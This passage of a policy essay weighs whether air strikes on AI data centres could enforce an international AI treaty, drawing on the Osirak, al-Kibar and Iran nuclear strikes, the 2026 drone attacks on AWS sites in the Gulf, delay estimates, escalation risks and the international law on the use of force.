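Iran's nuclear programme was far larger than Iraq's or Syria's, and far more of it survived. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites* reports that Israel destroyed the above-ground part of a pilot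 plant at Natanz.

Damage to the plant at Fordow, which is inside a mountain, was much harder to judge. The IAEA said bombs had hit the site but that it could not determine the damage inside the enrichment halls. Its head, Rafael Grossi, expected the damage to be very significant because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. Attackers who bomb a buried site may not know for months whether they succeeded.

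Before the war, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, so the attacks added about six months. The estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of a second war. In that war, the United States concentrated on conventional military targets, while Israel hit several nuclear ones. Some analysts told Reuters that few major nuclear targets remained that aircraft could destroy easily and safely.

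These figures are the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, not how long the attacks stopped its programme. Iranian officials said the damage had ended enrichment, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In late October 2026, sixteen months after the first attacks, Grossi saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). By that measure, the interruption lasted more than six months. But Iran was also under threat of further bombing for the whole period, so the June 2025 attacks alone did not cause the interruption.

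The attacks did not remove Iran's uranium. Before June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% needed for weapons. By the IAEA's calculation, this would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The Institute for Science and International Security noted in late 2025 that the IAEA still believed the uranium had not left the three main sites, although Iran might have moved it within them. In November 2025, Grossi said Iran had the knowledge and material for "a few nuclear weapons" but would need time to rebuild its industrial base, according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025).

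Outsiders also know less about the programme than they did before the bombing. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. They have not returned to any of the bombed sites. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that satellite images showed regular activity at the bombed sites, but inspectors could not tell what it was. Grossi's finding about repairs therefore cannot rule out work elsewhere.

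Iran says it cannot discuss restarting inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear facilities, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American intelligence analysts judged in July 2026 that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position. A similar refusal of inspections would be a serious problem for an AI treaty, which would rely on inspectors to find the chips that an attack had missed.

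| Attack | Damage | Delay | What the country did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Reactor destroyed before it started | One route to a bomb closed, no agreed figure | Began a secret weapons programme |
| al-Kibar, 2007 | Reactor destroyed before it started | No known revival | Cleared the site and refused further inspections |
| Iran, June 2025 | Three enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged | About six months added to the time needed for a bomb | Kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |

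### The 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The war that began on 28 February 2026 gave the first direct evidence of what an attack does to large commercial data centres. On 2 March Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near one in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted by The National (2026), AWS said the strikes had damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that in some cases water from firefighting had caused further damage.

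More attacks followed before AWS could finish repairs. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain operation again later in March, though AWS did not confirm a direct hit, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a Financial Times source familiar with the situation, who said an Iranian strike damaged the operation again at the start of April. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but didn't name the company.

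AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that an ordinary accident should affect only one. This design protected customers in Bahrain when the first zone failed in March, but the whole region became unavailable when a second failed in April. On 30 April AWS said that neither the Bahrain region nor the UAE region could support customers' applications and that repairs would take several more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

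On 15 September, more than six months into the outage, AWS said that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the UAE (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that some customers permanently lost data they had not copied elsewhere.

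The damage to the computers may have been modest. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* reports that an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider listed 14 server racks out of service and five more affected in the worst-hit UAE building. This account is second-hand and covers one building early in the war. If it is accurate, the site stayed closed more because of the condition of the building and its equipment than because of the loss of servers.

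AWS's customers recovered much faster than its buildings. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions before the second zone failed. Most in the UAE later resumed elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Careem, a Dubai-based ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its work overnight and reported full service the next day, according to Centrum.cz.

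Other attacks could cause shorter or longer outages. AWS was working in a war zone, with further strikes likely and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz blocked. A government determined to finish a secret training run might repair a building faster than a company that could send its customers elsewhere. But a few drones did this damage, and a larger attack could destroy far more of a site.

### Copied weights, moved chips and dispersed sites

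Careem's quick recovery points to the main limit on using force against AI, which is that a developer can copy a model, unlike the uranium in a bomb. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a single portable drive. Destroying the cluster that trained a finished model does not remove the model if somebody has stored a copy in another country.

An unfinished model is almost as easy to protect. The saved state of a run would be larger, around 10 terabytes for a model of that size, because it includes other numbers that the training method needs. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could send that to another site in a little over two hours, so a careful developer could lose less than a day's work in an attack. The code and the lessons of earlier experiments would also survive.

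A strike can still limit how widely a country uses its model. Two servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to run a model like DeepSeek-V3, but they would serve few users. MIRI's treaty would leave that number of chips unmonitored. A fleet of thousands of AI systems doing research, which is what Hendrycks fears most, needs many more chips, and an attack would slow the fleet in proportion to the chips it destroyed. Force is therefore more useful against a project that needs to keep computing than against a model that is already dangerous as a single copy.

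Owners can also move their chips. A warning like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose would give them time to do so, as well as a chance to back down. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has about 1,250 servers, which weigh some 160 tonnes in total, so a convoy of lorries could move them. The servers would be useless without another site that had 15 MW of power and suitable cooling, but a government expecting an attack could prepare one.

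The threat of attack is already changing how governments build data centres. The UAE had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. After the Iranian attacks, officials began revising the plan and will probably spread most of it across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. They are also considering underground sites, air defences and blast-resistant concrete. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that construction has generally continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects across the Gulf. The attacks therefore seem to have changed where and how these projects are built more than how much is built.

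Spreading chips across several sites reduces the damage any one attack can do. If a developer split China's smuggled chips, using the median estimate of their number, equally among ten sites and an attacker destroyed nine, the remaining site could still complete a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP in just over three weeks. Burying sites protects them better but, as MAIM's supporters point out, it also takes the developer time and money.

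### How much time a strike could buy

The delay from a strike depends mostly on what the developer has left. Suppose a run has *r* days of work remaining, the strike destroys *l* days of work that nobody had copied elsewhere, and the developer needs *m* days to resume on a cluster with a fraction *f* of the original speed. The run then finishes late by

*m* + (*r* + *l*) / *f* − *r*

days. The table applies this to a 90-day run on 100,000 H100s that an attack stops on day 60, with one day's work lost. The fourth row uses a slightly different calculation, because the cluster grows as chips arrive.

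| What the developer has left | Time before work resumes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| An equal cluster elsewhere | One week | 8 days |
| A cluster a quarter of the size | One week | 101 days |
| No cluster, but 100,000 new chips on order | 122 days, the time xAI took to build Colossus | 123 days |
| No cluster, and 48,000 new chips a year | Each chip starts work when it arrives | About 6 months |
| No cluster and no source of chips | Unknown | Until it finds chips |
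| A copy of the finished model | – | None |

A supply of 48,000 chips a year, a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China in 2025, would limit the delay from a strike to six months. The effect of a strike therefore depends heavily on the sanctions that accompany it. The six-month estimate is optimistic for the developer, because it assumes that a site is ready to take the chips and that there is no second attack.

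A run near the limit in MIRI's treaty could finish before any of these measures stopped it, so a strike would have to come before the run began. The strike would delay the run until the owner replaced the cluster or gathered enough chips for a slower run. With a hundred surviving H100s, the run would take about four months.

Force is most likely to work against a country in a position like Syria's in 2007, with one large site, imported equipment, no chip industry and no finished model. A strike combined with a strict embargo might stop such a country for years. A country with money and determination, like Iraq, could also lose a lot of time, but would probably build its next cluster somewhere harder to find.

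The United States and China have many large data centres, and China has its own chip industry. If Huawei made two million chips a year, which the Council on Foreign Relations assumes as a deliberately generous figure, it would make 100,000 in less than three weeks, although each would be weaker than an H100. A single strike on either country would probably delay a project by weeks or a few months. To delay it by years, an attacker would have to keep striking new sites as they opened, or destroy the factories that supply them.

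## Would an attack escalate, and would it be lawful?

Delaying a training run by a few months would not justify a strike that starts a war. The danger depends largely on how the target can retaliate. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed their nuclear sites. Members of an AI agreement might also have to confront a nuclear-armed state that never joined, or one of the two governments that wrote the rules.

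### A weak state outside the agreement

Neither Iraq nor Syria retaliated when Israel bombed their reactors at Osirak and al-Kibar. Iraq held back partly because it was already at war with Iran. Israel refused to confirm the al-Kibar attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to deny having lost a reactor and do nothing. An attacker acting under MIRI's draft treaty would not have this advantage, because it would have to explain the strike publicly.

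Iran's retaliation for attacks has varied widely in scale. In June 2025 the United States bombed three nuclear sites in one night, and Iran answered with a single missile attack on an American base in Qatar, which it had signalled in advance. It fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, whose campaign was much broader. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that in February 2026, after American and Israeli attacks across Iran, Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. This suggests that a narrow strike provokes less retaliation than a broad one, although Iran also had good reason to avoid a long war with the United States in 2025.

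A weak state can still deter an attack. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response, and the United States negotiated instead. A weak state might also have a nuclear-armed ally, which would make attacking it much more dangerous.

### A nuclear-armed state outside the agreement

No country has openly bombed a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme to end it. The Soviet Union came close in 1969, when its troops were fighting China's on their border and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and could have done far less damage than the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders did not attack. Fear of a long conventional war and American opposition may have influenced them as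 much as China's few bombs.

Nuclear-armed states have suffered conventional attacks without using nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan struck each other's military bases in May 2025 and stopped fighting after four days. The next month, Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia continued to fight with conventional weapons. A conventional strike on a Russian data centre would therefore not automatically lead to nuclear war.

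These cases are less reassuring if the target's leaders think their country's survival depends on the AI project. Delaney points out that AI facilities are closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so its government may take an attack on them more seriously than the attacker intended. A likely first response is an attack of similar size on the attacker's data centres and a nuclear warning. The attacker would then have to decide whether to continue, knowing that the project might already have moved elsewhere.

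### A strike on the United States or China

MIRI's draft treaty would allow members to use force against one another, including the two that control its council. Mazarr's objection that neither could destroy the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons applies to a strike between those two. After a limited strike, the target would still have most of its chips and much less reason to keep obeying the halt. The attacker would probably resume its own training for fear of falling behind, and the agreement could collapse.

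Scher and colleagues recognise a similar choice. They write that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of voiding the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They also suggest ways for two powers to restrain each other without bombing:

- Each could install kill switches in the other's clusters.
- New chips could require continuing approval from several governments.
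- Members could put important data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them if a member withdrew.

The draft treaty includes none of these options. Kill switches would be faster and less deadly than missiles, but a government that feared a conflict might use them first, shutting down computing that the other country's economy relied on. Placing data centres in third countries would shift the risk to the host countries.

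The two governments might also misjudge each other's threats. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so American leaders might wrongly dismiss a serious one. He also thinks attacks on AI sites would seem less extreme if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. Both sides would then find it harder to tell an attempt to stop an AI project from preparation for a larger assault.

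### Retaliation against data centres

Iran's attacks on Amazon in March 2026 showed how exposed the countries with the most data centres are. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens of possible targets belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies, according to Balents (2026). SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, cites civil-society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

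These attacks were part of a wider war, so they don't show that a strike on one data centre would start a series of reprisals. But a country that wanted to retaliate in kind would find many American-owned data centres to target in states that had not joined the original attack, as Iran did in Bahrain and the UAE. Governments hosting them might therefore refuse to support a strike, or demand protection first.

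### Mistaken intelligence

In 1998 the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, believing it was involved in making nerve gas. The evidence never convinced many outside experts, and the factory had made much of the country's medicine. An AI cluster would be even harder to identify, because the chips look the same whatever they are computing.

Even good intelligence can produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 suspected sites are breaking the rules, and analysts correctly identify 90% of those but wrongly accuse 5% of the innocent ones. They would accuse nine guilty sites and four or five innocent ones, so about two-thirds of their accusations would be correct. Inspections could improve that accuracy, but a state that refuses them may be hiding either a violation or ordinary military secrets.

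*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) is a collection of essays that considers whether the period before human-level AI arrives is more dangerous than the race that follows. In it, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty in the earlier period raises the risk of miscalculation. That risk would be a particular problem for a treaty under which states would act long before anyone has built a dangerous system.

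### Data centres that serve civilians and armies

A strike on a cluster may also disable services unrelated to the training run. In 2021 a fire at one French data centre took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). After Iran's drones hit the Amazon sites, people in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. An attack could kill people far from the building if hospitals used the same site for patient records.

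An attacker may not know any of this beforehand. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026), says that cloud systems are often opaque even to the companies that provide them. The same data centre might also process military intelligence or help to detect incoming missiles. If it stopped working, a nuclear-armed government could mistake an attack on an AI project for the start of an attempt to disarm it.

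Hendrycks and his co-authors propose building data centres in remote places partly to reduce this danger. That would work best for data centres used only for training. If a remote site also rented spare capacity to banks and armies, an attack would put fewer people near the explosion at risk but would still cause disruption elsewhere.

### Pressure to attack before a project finishes

A developer can copy a finished model to another country, so a government that means to use force has to attack before training ends. This deadline leaves less time to check the intelligence or negotiate. Political scientists would call such an attack preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later.

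Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from their study that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because warning leaders may help them prepare but may also persuade them that they cannot let a rival go first. Scher and colleagues need leaders to take the danger seriously before those leaders will sign a treaty, so their campaign could raise the risk of an attack if belief in powerful AI spreads faster than agreement on a treaty.

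Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes similar behaviour in a role-playing board game whose players represent governments and technology companies. Players who thought their governments were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, so the game is better evidence that people find the reasoning plausible than of how often leaders would act on it.

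*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race to build such AI. Rivals in its models can settle into sabotaging each other, but the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. When the models include dangers to everyone, such as losing control of an AI system, rivals can have reason to cooperate against the spread of AI. The result depends on whether each government thinks a rival's AI threatens only that rival's enemies or the whole world, including the country that built it.

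### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. *Attacking Big Data*, a summary of a 2024 book chapter by the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, lists three exceptions: consent from the other state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence.

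Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before the attack begins. Those who support a right to act earlier usually start from the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces in Canada crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be proportionate.

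An unfinished training run would rarely meet that test. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They wrote before the current generation of models, but more capable models would not remove the main legal difficulty. A government can build a dangerous system without deciding to attack anyone, and accidentally losing control of it would not be an armed attack in the usual sense.

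MIRI's Article XII claims a right to act when a state is developing superintelligence or "imminently intends" to start. Webster's test requires an imminent attack, so Article XII could allow action years earlier.

The best legal argument for a strike is that waiting would remove the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. Some lawyers accept a similarly broad idea of imminence, especially for terrorism, but they still generally require evidence that somebody plans to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja offer a possible answer in defence of MAIM, arguing that a bid for total dominance can itself be an act of war, so sabotaging it would be self-defence. Most governments have not accepted this. If they did, China or Russia could use the same reasoning to justify attacking American data centres, since American companies openly say they want to build superintelligence.

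Cyber sabotage is legally less risky than an air strike. Corn and Jensen think most cyber operations, such as secretly corrupting the data used for training, would not amount to force. Such operations could still be unlawful if they coerced another state in matters it has the right to decide for itself. Many lawyers think Stuxnet did amount to force, though no state had formally said so when Corn and Jensen wrote. The early steps on MAIM's escalation ladder might therefore be lawful even if an air strike was not.

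### Resolution 487

Israel argued that it had acted in self-defence when it attacked Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, adopted on 19 June 1981. The United States voted in favour, according to the Council's voting record (1981).

The resolution also recognised Iraq's right to redress and told Israel not to attack again or threaten to, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States delayed some deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel, then resumed them within months. Israel therefore faced few consequences for breaking the law, which may be why Yudkowsky finds the Osirak precedent encouraging and lawyers usually find it discouraging.

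The Council stressed that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that the IAEA had found its safeguards to be working. It called the attack a serious threat to the whole inspection system. An attack on an AI cluster that inspectors had already approved would raise the same objection, because other states would ask what they gained by letting inspectors in. A state that had built a cluster in secret and refused inspections would get less sympathy if it were attacked. The Council did not condemn Israel's attack on Syria's undeclared reactor in 2007, but that did not make the attack lawful.

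The resolution also refers to threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. By that reasoning, the explicit warnings that MIRI and Yudkowsky recommend could break the law even if they worked.

### Could a treaty authorise force against an outsider?

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not agreed to it. MIRI's treaty could bar its members from retaliating, but it could not remove a non-member's protection under the UN Charter, which takes priority over other treaties. Threatening to attack a country until it signed would not solve this, because the Convention makes a treaty void if a state joined under an unlawful threat of force.

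Consent might justify a strike on a member, but this is uncertain because a government that signed Article XII could later object to the attack or say it never agreed to this particular one. Article XV of the draft would keep a state exposed to force after it left, even though its consent would probably have ended.

Authorisation from the UN Security Council would give an attack its strongest legal basis. The Council can act against a threat to peace before anyone attacks, and its binding decisions apply to every UN member. In 2004 it required all states, whether or not they had signed the relevant treaties, to prevent terrorists from obtaining weapons of mass destruction. It could similarly set a worldwide limit on AI training and authorise force against a state that broke it.

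Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council could authorise a strike on a weak state if none of those five vetoed it. It might do the same for a nuclear-armed state without a veto, such as North Korea. Russia, the United States and China could each block action against themselves, so the Council is unlikely to authorise a strike on any of them.

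### Which data centres may an attacker hit?

A government with a lawful reason to use force must still choose a lawful target. The law of armed conflict applies equally to a state defending itself and to an aggressor. It allows an attacker to hit a building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Most lawyers say the attacker must treat the building as civilian if there is doubt.

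The law on military targets is a serious problem for strikes on AI training. According to Just Security, a data centre can be a lawful target only if the armed forces are using it or are going to use it. Having trained a model that an army later adopted is not enough. A commercial company's cluster might therefore remain a civilian object even if the model it was training could endanger everyone. Supporters of a treaty would need to change this rule, or show in each case that the project had a military purpose.

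A site that serves both an army and civilians can be a lawful target, but lawyers disagree about how to count the civilian part. The United States and Israel treat a building that cannot be attacked in sections as wholly military. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must weigh damage to the civilian servers against the military advantage, and use a less destructive method if one is feasible. Under both views, the attacker must consider people in and around the building. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also considers whether technicians could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. SMEX would treat no data centre as a lawful target.

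### Comparing the expected losses

The law does not settle whether a strike would save lives. A simple comparison can show what somebody has to believe to think that it would. Suppose that the intelligence about a project is right with probability *q*. If it is right, a strike reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by *d*. The catastrophe would cause a loss *A*. The strike also adds a chance *e* of a major war that would cause a loss *W*. The strike then lowers the expected loss only if

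*q* × *d* × *A* > *e* × *W*

The table gives losses as deaths, and all its numbers are illustrative. In both columns, a catastrophe kills all eight billion people and a major nuclear war kills two billion.

| | Supporter's numbers | Critic's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the intelligence is right, *q* | 90% | 50% |
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe, *d* | 10 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
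| Added chance of major war, *e* | 5% | 5% |
| Expected deaths avoided | 720 million | 4 million |
| Expected deaths from war | 100 million | 100 million |
| Result | Strike | Do not strike |

Most of the disagreement is about *d*. The supporter might think that the project has a 50% chance of causing extinction and that a strike, followed by continued enforcement, would remove a fifth of that danger. The critic might accept the 10% chance of extinction from AI that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, but that figure covers all future AI development. If this project accounts for a fiftieth of the total danger and a strike removes half of the project's share, *d* is only 0.1 percentage points.

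The strike is worthwhile if *e*, the added chance of major war, is no more than 36% on the supporter's numbers, or below 0.2% on the critic's. A strike on an isolated weak state might meet the 0.2% limit, but one on Russia or China would not. When *e* is that small, the comparison would also need to include deaths from the strike itself and the risk of a smaller regional war.

Scher and colleagues regard extinction as far worse than other disasters because humanity could not recover. Counting future generations would make *A* much larger but leave *W* much the same, if civilisation survived the war. If *A* were a hundred times larger, even the critic's numbers would favour a strike. Critics can object that this reasoning would let anyone use a tiny chance of extinction to justify a war. They can also question whether *d* is positive. If an attack on China caused both powers to abandon a halt,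 the danger might rise, and a larger *A* would then strengthen the case against attacking.

### Whether a threat could replace a strike

Supporters do not want to bomb anyone, and expect a believable threat to make bombing unnecessary. Suppose that a threat stops a project with probability *s* and that the state making it attacks only when it fails. The threat would then lower the expected loss if

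*q* × *d* × *A* > (1 − *s*) × *e* × *W*

With the critic's numbers, the threat would have to work more than 96% of the time. This is the best argument for announcing red lines early, as Yudkowsky recommends, even for someone who thinks an actual strike would be a mistake. The argument assumes that the threat does not cause an arms race or an early attack.

But if the threat failed, the leaders who made it would face the first comparison again. On the critic's numbers, they would do better to back down, and a rival that expected this would ignore the threat. So the rival would believe the threat only if it thought those leaders held something like the supporter's view. Scher and colleagues want the threat to work even on governments that wrongly believe superintelligence would be safe. Such a government would have to understand that its opponents feared extinction enough to risk nuclear war,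 even though it thought their fear was mistaken.

Governments could make that fear easier to believe by stopping their own training first. An alliance that had given up large profits and a military advantage would have shown that it took the danger seriously. Under MAIM, by contrast, the powers making the threats would still be developing advanced AI, so a rival might reasonably conclude that they mainly feared losing the race.
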